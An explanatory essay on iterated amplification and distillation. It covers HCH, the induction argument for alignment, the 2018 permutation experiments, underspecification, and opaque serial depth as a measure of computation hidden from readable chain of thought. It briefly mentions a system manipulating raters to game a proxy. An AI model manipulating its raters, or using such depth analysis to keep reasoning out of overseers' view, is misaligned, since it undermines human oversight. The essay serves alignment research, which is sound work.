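# Iterated amplification and distillation: how errors enter when a fast model imitates slow, decomposed reasoning

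## What is iterated amplification and distillation, and why replace slow reasoning with a fast copy?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to do or to judge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in a series of essays starting in 2016. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) formalized the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tested it on small computational puzzles. A person answers a hard question slowly, by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to several copies of an AI model. A new model then learns to give the same answers directly, without splitting the question. Copies of this new model become the helpers for the next round, in which the person takes on harder questions. If all goes well, the final model can do things the person never could,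 and it still answers as the person would have wanted.

### Tasks with no training signal

To learn, a machine learning system needs a training signal, which is some measure of how well it is doing. For some tasks, a short program can compute the signal, such as by checking who won a game of Go or whether a list of numbers is in order. For other tasks, a person supplies it, such as by labelling an image or rating how well a car drove.

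Christiano and colleagues were interested in harder tasks, which they described as "beyond human scale". Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs well or take in enough of the situation to judge how an AI is doing them. One could use the eventual outcomes as feedback, but measuring economic growth over several years would provide that feedback very slowly.

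Developers tend to pick a proxy instead, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. User satisfaction, for instance, is easy to collect and has some connection to long-term benefit. But a capable system that optimizes hard for the proxy can get high ratings in ways that benefit nobody, such as manipulating the people who give them. The missing signal is therefore a safety problem as well as a practical one.

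Iterated amplification requires less of the person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still divide a piece of it into smaller pieces, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. For example, a security engineer cannot defend a large network alone, but can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After enough splitting, one of the pieces is to judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious, which an engineer can do.

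### The loop

The notation is light. H is the human, X is the current model, and Amplify(H, X) is the composite system in which H works with several copies of X. Given a question Q, the composite works like this:

1. H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of X returns a subanswer A₁.
2. H reads A₁ and poses another subquestion, and so on up to Qₖ and Aₖ.
3. H reads all the subanswers and writes a final answer, A.

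*Decomposition* means splitting a question into subquestions and combining their answers. A *transcript* is the record of one run, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). *Amplification* means building this stronger but slower system from the person and the copies. The *slow procedure* is the amplified system with all its intermediate steps.

*Distillation* comes next. A model trains on the slow procedure's answers until it can go from Q to A directly. The result is the *fast copy*, which answers without carrying out the visible steps. Numbering the models by round, the whole scheme fits on one line:

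Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ))

At first, X₀ answers at random, so H ignores its subanswers and the composite is no better than H alone. But H can answer some simple questions without help, and the model learns to answer those. H can then use the model's reliable answers to simple questions to work out slightly harder ones, which the next model learns to answer too.

The gain in each round can be small. Christiano and colleagues needed only that a person working with several copies of X does better than one copy of X, and they thought even a 10% improvement would give the model something to learn from. They also ran the steps continuously and in parallel, so the model was always learning from a target that kept improving. Treating the steps as separate rounds makes the process easier to reason about and changes little in the argument. To save the person's time, they trained a second model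 to imitate H's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining subanswers. In their experiments, the original H was a hand-written program rather than a person.

Their everyday example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. An AI could learn to imitate people's judgments about the designs, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from how real systems fared, but each new result takes ten years to arrive. In the loop, a planner acts as H and asks one copy of X which design would be more useful, another which would cost less overall, and a third to look for risks. Suppose the copies reply that the first design serves more people, that the second is a fifth cheaper, and that the first depends on a difficult tunnel. The planner weighs these answers and picks the second design.

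The weighing involves value judgments, such as how much money convenience is worth and which risks the city should accept. These judgments are implicit in how the planner combines the subanswers. Since nobody writes them down as a formula for the model to maximize, the model has to learn them from the planner's final answers, along with everything else it learns about transit.

The subquestion about cost is also a training question. When it comes up, a planner splits it again, into what comparable projects cost, how much disruption construction would cause, what maintenance would cost, and what interest the city would pay on its debt. The model learns to give the answer that this longer analysis would have produced. After that, a planner who faces the original choice and asks about cost gets an answer with an extra layer of analysis behind it from a single call. For this to work, the training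 questions have to cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about.

### Why not just use the slow system?

One could skip distillation and let every subquestion go to another person, who splits it again, and so on down. The cost rules this out. If each question produces b subquestions and the splitting goes d levels deep, the number of questions to answer is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

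If each question is split into five subquestions for ten levels, the decomposition contains about 12.2 million questions. At ten minutes each, answering them all for one transit decision would take a person about 232 years of uninterrupted work.

Distillation keeps the work in each round constant. A training answer needs one person's decisions (or those of the model that imitates the person) and a handful of calls to the current model, however deep the imagined tree, because that model already stands in for everything further down. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, wrote that the training is meant to let the model bypass the expensive amplification process. After enough rounds, a single call to the fast copy is meant to approximate what an exponentially large team would have concluded.

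The imaginary end point of all this has a name. Christiano, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), pictured a person called Hugh with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates what Hugh would answer if he could use the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, with no bottom. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* arrives at the same object from the practical side. Ought, a non-profit that studied decomposition, starts with a person who can make sub-calls to further copies up to some fixed total, and HCH is what remains when the total has no limit. (A later essay extended the definition as "strong HCH", and, as *Epistemology of HCH* notes, the original now goes by "weak HCH".)

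Nobody can run HCH. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that even the version built from a trained predictor is only a limit, because each level needs its own training process and there are infinitely many levels. HCH is useful as the ideal that the fast copy should approximate after many rounds, and it is also a ceiling on what the method can achieve. In the forum thread *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano wrote that he still thought the method was a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though more a research direction than a finished algorithm. But he saw limits on what models trained this way could do, and had come to think that the models' capability bounds the size of the tree they can stand in for. Those limits led him to a successor, imitative generalization, which rests on very similar assumptions and is bounded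 by HCH in much the same way.

A second reason for wanting a fast copy is competition from other developers. Christiano holds that a safe system must be *competitive*, meaning that it does a job about as well and as cheaply as any unsafe system someone could build with the same techniques. If the safe system cost a thousand times as much, competitive pressure would push people toward the unsafe one, and the safe design would not protect anyone.

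In 2017 Christiano gave illustrative numbers for an overhead he would be happy with. If the slow procedure costs a thousand times as much to run as the model, but training calls on it only once for every ten thousand runs of the model, it adds 10% to the cost of training. Another 10% for whatever else safe training requires brings the total overhead to 20%. The overhead stays this low because the slow procedure runs only during training, and rarely even then. A company that used it to answer every customer's question would pay a thousand times as much per answer as it would using the model.

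### AlphaGo Zero and the missing score

A loop like this had already worked in board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a version called expert iteration and applied it to the game of Hex. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* as part of an effort to reach superhuman play with no human input. Christiano posted his essay on AlphaGo Zero a day later.

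AlphaGo Zero learns two functions of the board position: p, which predicts the move the program will eventually choose, and v, which predicts which player will win. To pick a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game, using p and v to focus on the promising ones. The search finds better moves than p would alone. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's choice directly. This improves the next search, which produces better moves for p to learn to predict. Here, the tree search is the slow procedure and p is the fast copy.

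AlphaGo Zero closely resembles iterated amplification, and it can fairly be counted as evidence that a model can keep improving by imitating a slower version of itself. It is weaker evidence about iterated amplification, because the rules of Go determine who won each game, and that result corrects errors from outside the loop. If p comes to overrate a bad move, games that follow that move will tend to end in losses, training on those losses will lower v for the resulting positions, and the search will choose the move less often.

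Iterated amplification has no such score. Christiano and colleagues name this as the key difference from expert iteration, since the standard for a good answer exists only in the way H splits questions and combines the replies. OpenAI likewise said that iterated amplification has to build a signal from scratch, while expert iteration reinforces one that already exists. In the planner example, if a copy of X underestimates maintenance costs and the planner fails to notice, the mistake passes into the final answer and the next model trains on it, because there is no separate score to check the answer against.

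In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader observed that somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps p from drifting completely away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and added that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another reader asked whether the model isn't grounded too, since at some point H answers with no model to consult. The reply was that this holds when people are producing training data, but a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both sides play at random, and a model answering questions gets nothing comparable from its own simulations. This seems right, because the questions H can answer alone anchor only the bottom of the process, and everything above them depends on each round having copied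 the last one well.

### The argument for safety

The case for thinking the final model would be safe has the form of a mathematical induction. Call a system *aligned* if it is trying to do what the people using it want. The argument needs three premises:

1. The human H is aligned.
2. If H and Xₙ are aligned, then Amplify(H, Xₙ) is aligned.
3. If Amplify(H, Xₙ) is aligned, then so is Xₙ₊₁, the model distilled from it.

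The first model learns from H alone, which provides the base case of the induction. The second and third premises then extend alignment to the models trained in later rounds, however many there are. In his preface to a sequence of essays on the method, Christiano described the hope that, at every point in training, a team of the smartest models so far would be fit to oversee the training of a slightly smarter one, "starting the induction from an aligned human". He said this would follow if several hopes worked out, and he explicitly called the whole a research program.

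Each premise has its critics, including some who doubt that a team of well-meaning members must be well-meaning as a whole. But the second premise has an advantage over the third, because a person or a model that people already trust makes every decision in the slow procedure, and the transcript shows what each of them contributed. In distillation, an automatic process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the fast model's answers match those of the slow procedure, and nobody decides how the fast model will arrive at them. A commenter on the AlphaGo Zero essay thought that making this step safe was the hardest challenge in the approach. Another commenter pointed to possible remedies: training against inputs chosen to make the model fail, formal verification, and tools for looking inside the model.

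The first commenter doubted that those remedies would keep models competitive, arguing that a training method restricted enough for people to trust would probably produce much weaker models than an unrestricted one. When asked for numbers, they gave a 5% chance that a developer could build an aligned general-purpose system this way in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 60% chance for at most a hundred times. These are one reader's guesses, not based on data, and Christiano was more optimistic. But they illustrate how making distillation safe can conflict with keeping models competitive.

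### Gradient descent and two kinds of fidelity

In the 2018 paper distillation is ordinary supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the answer attached. The fast copy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For any question the network assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training begins with N pairs of a question Qᵢ and the slow procedure's answer Aᵢ, and a *loss* that measures how badly the network predicts those answers:

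L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(Aᵢ | Qᵢ)

The loss is zero if the network gives every recorded answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Gradient descent is the procedure for reducing it. Calculus gives the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and the procedure takes a small step the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

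Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples rather than all of them, and training repeats the step many times. The network ends up producing its answers by whatever method these steps happen to lead to, and nobody chooses that method.

A fast copy can be faithful in two ways. *Output fidelity* is how often it gives the answer the slow procedure would give, on a stated set of questions. *Procedural fidelity* is whether it computes the same intermediate results as the slow procedure and uses them in the same way.

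A toy case makes the difference plain. Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The adding program goes one number at a time and keeps a running total, so for n = 5 it passes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. The formula program computes n(n + 1)/2, multiplies 5 by 6, halves the result and also prints 15. The two agree for every n, so as a copy of the adding program the formula program has perfect output fidelity. It has no procedural fidelity, since it never computes the running totals at all. (It is also the better program, so a copy can be unfaithful in this sense and none the worse for it.)

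The words "uses them in the same way" also matter. Suppose a program keeps the running total but discards it at the end and prints the result of the formula instead. It would produce the same intermediate results as the adding program: 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. But if the 6 were changed to a 7 partway through, the adding program would print 16, while this program would still print 15 because its output doesn't depend on the running total.

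The phrase "on a stated set of questions" matters just as much, because a model can match on those questions and fail on others. A program that has memorized the sums for n up to 100 matches the adding program perfectly on those hundred questions but cannot answer for n = 101. In the transit example, suppose that in 95 of every 100 training questions, the design the planner chose was also the cheaper one. A model that looked only at price would score 95% on output fidelity over similar questions without considering who rides the trains or what might go wrong. If a city then asked about a cheap design whose main tunnel floods every spring, the planner would ask a copy of X about risks, learn about the flooding and turn the design down, but the model would recommend it.

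## What does the training step actually copy?

In the transit example, the model that used only price made its mistake about the flooded tunnel because it had learned from the planner's final choices and not from the questions that led to them. Christiano and colleagues also trained the models in their 2018 experiments on final answers alone. Their setup is small enough to examine one part at a time.

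### Four processes at once

Every question in these experiments comes with a *context*, a set of facts that the answer depends on, such as the list of links in a network. H, here a short program standing in for the person, looks up one fact at a time and always gets the correct one. It never reads the whole context, whereas X takes in all the facts before it answers anything. This difference exists before any training.

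Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers questions from a training mix, D, with help from copies of X. The system stores each full transcript.
2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, which are the subquestions and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers more questions from D, again with copies of X. The system keeps each question Q and final answer A and drops everything in between.
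4. X trains on the pairs (Q, A).

All of X's training answers come from the third process, so H only has to provide enough examples to train H′. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than a model learning a whole task, because it learns only how to split questions and combine replies. But H′ also has to respond to X's subanswers, which change as X improves, so H′ has to keep training as long as X does.

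### What the two losses contain

Treat the context as part of Q. For H′, with parameters φ, the loss on one transcript is

L(φ) = −Σᵢ log p_φ(Qᵢ | Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁) − log p_φ(A | Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ)

Every subquestion has its own term here. The subanswers appear only as information to predict from, since X supplies them.

X's loss is the ordinary distillation loss, with one term for each pair:

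−log p_θ(A | Q)

That term contains no subquestions and no subanswers. (A developer could put them in by training X on whole transcripts, but the 2018 experiments did not.) The subquestions still affect X, because they help determine A. All of that influence passes through one quantity, the probability that the slow procedure ends with the answer A:

q(A | Q) = Σ P(Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A | Q)

The sum runs over every possible set of subquestions and subanswers. X's average loss on Q is then −Σ q(A | Q) log p_θ(A | Q), summed over the possible answers. If two slow procedures reach the same final answers equally often, they have the same q, so they produce the same average loss and gradient for every θ. Replacing a planner who weighs ridership, cost and risk with one who copies the first planner's verdicts from a list would not change X's training.

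### One question worked through

Permutation powering is the simplest of the five tasks. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. Applying it m times to x gives σᵐ(x). The context lists where σ sends every element, and the question is to find σᵐ(x) for some m from 2 to 63.

H splits the question by halving the exponent:

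σ²ᵐ(x) = σᵐ(σᵐ(x))

σ²ᵐ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵐ(σᵐ(x)))

Take a permutation of eight elements, the smallest size in the experiments. Let it send 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1. Let it also send 3 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 to 3, and leave 6 where it is. To find σ¹³(1) by splitting all the way down, one would work through this tree:

```
σ¹³(1) = 5
├── σ⁶(1) = 2
│   ├── σ³(1) = 7
│   └── σ³(7) = 2
├── σ⁶(2) = 1
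│   ├── σ³(2) = 5
│   └── σ³(5) = 1
└── σ(1) = 5   (lookup)
```

Each σ³ at the bottom takes three lookups, so the whole tree has seven questions and 13 lookups. The tree for σ⁶³ has 31 questions and 63 lookups.

Training never builds the full tree of subquestions, because X directly answers the ones H′ asks. Suppose X already answers questions about σ⁶ correctly, and H′ is asked "What is σ¹³(1)?" H′ asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ⁶(2) and gets 1. H′ then looks up σ(1) and answers 5. X trains on a single pair, which matches the question and the list that defines σ with the answer 5. The pair doesn't include the intermediate answers, 2 and 1.

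Another way to get 5 is to use the length of the cycle containing 1. Four applications of σ bring 1 back to itself, so twelve do as well, and the thirteenth sends 1 to 5. In general, this cycle method counts the steps needed to return to x, divides the exponent by that count, and applies σ only as many times as the remainder. The method is correct for every permutation and exponent, so a model that used it would have perfect output fidelity, but it would have no procedural fidelity because it would never use the result of six steps to find the result of thirteen.

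X also trains on "What is σ⁶(1)?" as a separate question, and may well answer 2 when asked. But the loss does not require X to compute that 2 on the way to σ¹³(1). The training answers only push X's outputs to agree with one another, so that its answer for σ¹³ matches the result of applying its answers for σ⁶ twice and taking one more step. The cycle method also produces answers that agree in this way.

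### Five tasks and their cost

In each of the other four tasks, H's rule also turns a hard question into easier ones or improves on a rough answer, and the problem size grows from 8 to 64 during training. The last column shows how many times the experiment called H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it (simplified) | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after m applications of σ? | Ask about half as many applications, twice | 7,000 |
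| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if x := f(y, z) and so on back? | Ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate x from y? | Ask for the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
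| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with supervised learning, which needed tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification reached similar accuracy, at worst somewhat more slowly, without correct answers to the full questions. It needed only the thousands of calls to H in the table. OpenAI said the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

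Reducing the outside help increases the computation. Producing one pair takes 3 to 10 calls to X and as many to H′, and X trains on each pair about ten times. Generating the data therefore takes about as much computation as training on it, which roughly doubles the total per question. The researchers avoided a longer wait by generating the data on a second machine in parallel.

The researchers acknowledged how much they had simplified. Because H was a program, the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn their messier ways of doing it. All five tasks have correct answers that a computer can work out, which made progress easy to measure, but the intended tasks lack such answers. The experiments trained X by plain imitation, whereas the researchers expected many real applications to learn a reward from the slow procedure and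 train X to maximize it. They also started with a mix of questions that already covered the subquestions, which a designer would normally have to construct.

### A decomposition meant to be thrown away

The authors accepted this lack of fidelity. They wrote that the decomposition "is discarded as an artifact of training" and that the procedure X learns will generally not mirror it. X might solve a task in a completely different way from H, using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole.

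Christiano and colleagues considered this flexibility important to the method's usefulness. People can often divide a problem into easier parts, but solving the parts independently can take far more work than considering the problem whole. None of the five decompositions is efficient when run directly as a recursive program. All five tasks also have direct solutions, but OpenAI explained that the researchers pretended not to know them. They wanted X to find the direct solution by learning only from the pieces. By that standard, X would succeed if it discovered the cycle method instead of wasting computation by working through the whole tree internally.

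For permutation powering this is hard to dispute, because the cycle method is provably correct. There is no such proof for the transit planner's question. If a model reaches the planner's verdicts by an unknown method, the planner's careful subquestions are a reason to trust the training answers, but not the model's answers to a new kind of question. The experiments measured only the accuracy of X's answers, so they do not show which method X used in any of the five tasks.

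### Many functions fit the same pairs

Many different functions fit a finite list of questions and answers, and the loss is the same for all those that give the listed answers the same probabilities. This is called *underdetermination*. There are about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ permutations of 64 elements, so with 64 starting elements and 62 exponents there are about 5 × 10⁹² possible questions. The longest training runs in the 2018 paper would cover at most 640 million of them, even counting repeats. The training pairs are consistent with any of 64 answers to each remaining question.

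Nearly all of those functions are too absurd for any network to learn, but some plausible ones differ in ways that matter. In a random permutation of 64 elements, the cycle containing a given element is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 64. Suppose one model fails only when the cycle has more than 60 elements, and another fails equally often but at random. Both score about 94% on fresh questions from the training mix. On permutations that form a single cycle of 64 elements, the first model scores zero, while the second still scores about 94%.

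*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave this problem its usual name in machine learning. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper found the problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where models that performed similarly in testing could behave very differently in deployment.

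One response is to build the right mechanism into the model from the start. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, makes a similar argument about physics, where a network can learn to map forces directly to displacements without learning the equation that connects them. In his view, only some types of model can discover the mechanism, and only those generalize. This doesn't fully apply here, because the cycle method generalizes perfectly without using H's mechanism. A problem can have more than one correct mechanism, and generalization fails when the model learns a method that is correct only on the training mix.

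Even answers that match on every possible question leave the method open, as with the two programs for adding up the numbers from 1 to n. Neural networks have the same freedom. Take one with two layers and no nonlinear parts, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix M,

W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

The network on the right gives the same output as the original for every x, but its hidden layer holds MW₁x instead of W₁x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) moved at random through the solutions of such a network, so that the hidden layer kept changing while the output stayed fixed. The solutions differed in how sensitive they were to noise.

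Ordinary training can produce networks that give the same answers but differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the answer, the researchers replaced some units' values with values from a different string and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest group that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Perfect accuracy therefore did not determine how many units carried the answer, though a different number of units does not prove a different algorithm.

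### Where a mismatch can enter

The fast model can differ from the slow procedure because of five things: the imitation of H, the choice of training questions, noise in the training answers, the fast model's limits, and the optimizer's bias toward some solutions over others.

X learns from H′, the imitation of H, so any mistake in H′ becomes part of X's target. For odd exponents, H takes one extra step after the two half-powers. If H′ left that step out, the training answer for σ¹³(1) would be σ¹²(1), which is 1 instead of 5. An X that learned to answer 1 would copy H′'s mistake perfectly and so fail to match H. A few thousand examples are enough to teach a rule about odd numbers, but a planner's habits of judgment are harder to teach. Christiano and colleagues thought that modelling a person might take a high-quality language model.

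For permutation powering, the researchers split the exponents into five bands (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) and drew a fifth of the training questions from each. Halving an exponent always leads to the band below or to a lookup, so X trained on every subquestion that H′ would ask. If all exponents had been equally likely, more than half of the questions would have come from the top band and only about 3% from the bottom. If the training questions had left out 8–15, H′ would still have used X's untrained answers about σ⁸ to σ¹⁵ to produce the training answers for higher powers.

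The mix of questions can also affect whether X learns at all. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a related task in which a model applies k permutations from its input, alternating with k hidden ones that it has to learn. If the training data contain only the full k-step problem, a broad class of learning algorithms, used as a mathematical stand-in for gradient descent, needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k. If the data also include shorter problems, gradient descent on a suitable transformer (the type of network behind most language models, and the type X used) can learn the task with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with k. This works whether the shorter problems come first or are mixed in with the longer ones.

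Some of the noise in the 2018 training answers was deliberate. To find the first point on a shortest path, H asked X for a suggestion and compared it with a second suggestion, which was a random neighbor half the time. If neither suggestion was linked to the starting point, H returned a random neighbor. Many of the answers X learned from early in training were therefore guesses.

Scattered errors of this sort can do little harm. If the training answer is right 90% of the time and the errors have no pattern, the loss is lowest when X gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The answer X rates most likely is then always right. Errors with a pattern are worse, because X can learn the pattern. In practice X stayed somewhat less accurate than the system it was imitating. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) listed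 robustness to noise as an open question and asked whether some ways of splitting problems would tolerate noise better than others.

Evans and colleagues thought perfect distillation unlikely in general. They gave the example of multiplying large numbers, which a person can do by splitting them into digits but a small, simple network cannot learn to do in one call, even from correct answers. When a model cannot copy its target exactly, the closest copy it can make may be undesirable. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a robot learning to stack blocks from a person who succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. A robot that maximizes its chance of matching the person will therefore knock the pile over every time, because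 doing so matches the person 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does.

The 2018 experiments had a mild version of this problem. H could answer "?" when the subanswers were inconsistent or did not determine an answer. Suppose that 5% of training answers were "?" and the rest were spread evenly over 64 elements. A model that could not compute the power would minimize its loss by giving "?" a probability of 5% and each element about 1.5%, so its most likely answer would always be "?". Christiano and colleagues excluded these answers from the accuracy figure they used to decide when to make the problems harder, because a model can predict them without having learned the task.

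**How training selects a solution.** Gradient descent may not find a faithful copy even when the network could represent one. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reported image classifiers whose predictions differed substantially from those of the model they were imitating, although they had the capacity to match it perfectly. When several methods give the right answers, details of the setup can determine which one the network learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Which of two algorithms a network learned depended on its width and the strength of one component. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both algorithms carry out the same abstract scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level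 differences. Any claim that a network has copied a procedure therefore has to specify how much detail must match.

The closest evidence to permutation powering is in Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and asked for the correct arrangement after every step. This gave the models more guidance than X got, because it included every intermediate result. Even so, they found no sign that any model worked through the sequence one step at a time. Some models combined neighboring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on through the layers. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then worked out which of the remaining arrangements was correct.

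Both types were accurate on sequences up to about the training length. Beyond that, the models that combined neighbors generally stayed accurate to greater lengths, while the odd-or-even models could still tell whether the number of swaps was odd or even after they had begun to get the arrangement wrong. Which type emerged depended on the architecture and any earlier training, and in some cases only on the order of the training examples. Li and colleagues could also steer a model toward the odd-or-even method by first training it to report only whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

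## Can one fast pass compute what many slow steps compute?

Even if gradient descent always found the best parameters a network could have, some fast models would still fail to imitate the slow procedure, because no setting of their parameters reproduces its answers. Whether a network can represent a solution is therefore a separate question from whether training finds it, and comes first.

### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

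A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or part of one) in its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions, an operation called attention, and then processes that information. All positions do this at the same time, using only the previous layer's results. A longer input therefore increases the amount of parallel work but not the number of sequential steps.

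A model gets more steps by writing intermediate tokens, because each token joins the input and the next pass runs through all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, by writing T intermediate tokens, solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Without intermediate tokens it can do much less. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write none inside a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length to add much.

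The fast copy in the 2018 experiments, X, wrote no intermediate steps. Christiano and colleagues gave it six layers to process the context before it saw the question, and three more to process the question. It had the same nine layers to compute σ⁶³ as to compute σ².

### Measuring depth

Counting layers is a crude measure because some kinds of layer can do more than others and there is no agreed definition of a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth instead. A circuit is a set of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. For example, if each gate adds two numbers, a circuit that adds eight numbers one at a time has seven gates and a depth of seven. A circuit that adds them in pairs, then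 adds the totals in pairs until one remains, also has seven gates but a depth of only three.

The depth of a function is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it, so it measures how long the computation must take even with unlimited processors. There has to be a limit on the circuit's size, because a big enough lookup table can hold the answer to every possible input and needs little depth. For a network f with S parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined

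Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits of size polynomial in S that compute f, of the longest path.

Their gates either combine two numbers (for instance by adding, multiplying or taking the larger) or apply a function made of smooth pieces to one number. They marked the points in the computation that people can read, normally the prompt and every token the model writes. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. A chain of thought makes the whole computation longer without raising this figure much, because the count starts again at each token. A fast copy that answers in a single token has no readable points between the prompt and its answer, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of its whole computation.

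Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
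- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so extra width adds few steps. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, each sum would take ten steps instead of two, and the total would be 25.

The same is true of transformers. Each layer adds up rows of D numbers, where D is the vector length, and attention also adds up over the T tokens of the sequence. Adding the numbers in pairs takes about log₂ D steps for the first sum and log₂ T for the second. With L layers, the opaque serial depth is O(L(log T + log D)), where the O leaves out constant factors. It grows in proportion to the number of layers and very slowly with T and D. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter version, which has 26 layers, and 11,662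 for the 27-billion-parameter version, which has 62. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only about 2.6 times the bound.

Both figures are upper bounds, because the researchers measured one circuit for each model and a shallower one may exist. Their automatic calculator, which misses some ways to shorten the path, gave 5,728 for the smaller model. So if a task needs a depth of 20,000, the smaller model cannot do it in one pass. It may also be unable to do a task that needs a depth of 4,000, because its true depth may be lower and its layers perform only certain operations in a certain order. Most of the 4,490 steps add up long rows of numbers, so they do not correspond to steps of reasoning.

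Showing that a task doesn't fit also requires a lower bound on its depth, which mathematicians can seldom prove. Brown-Cohen and colleagues relied on widely believed conjectures that some problems solvable in polynomial time have no low-depth circuits. One of their examples is planning when the results of actions are partly random.

### The November 2026 revision

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research (2026) kept the basic idea but changed two parts of the definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had let the user decide which points are readable, whereas Sheffield and colleagues set conditions that a developer can check before training starts. The model must first have learned to produce its tokens from material people understand, such as text, code or images. The developer must not add new kinds of output or change the model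 so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues accepted the drawback that a chain of thought garbled by ordinary training still counts as readable.

The other change is to the circuit, where a gate can now be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and the number of gates is limited to 10²⁶. Because each gate does more and the researchers also ran some operations in parallel, their bound for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is only 1,954. The same model had a bound of 4,490 before, so depths can be compared only when they use the same definition.

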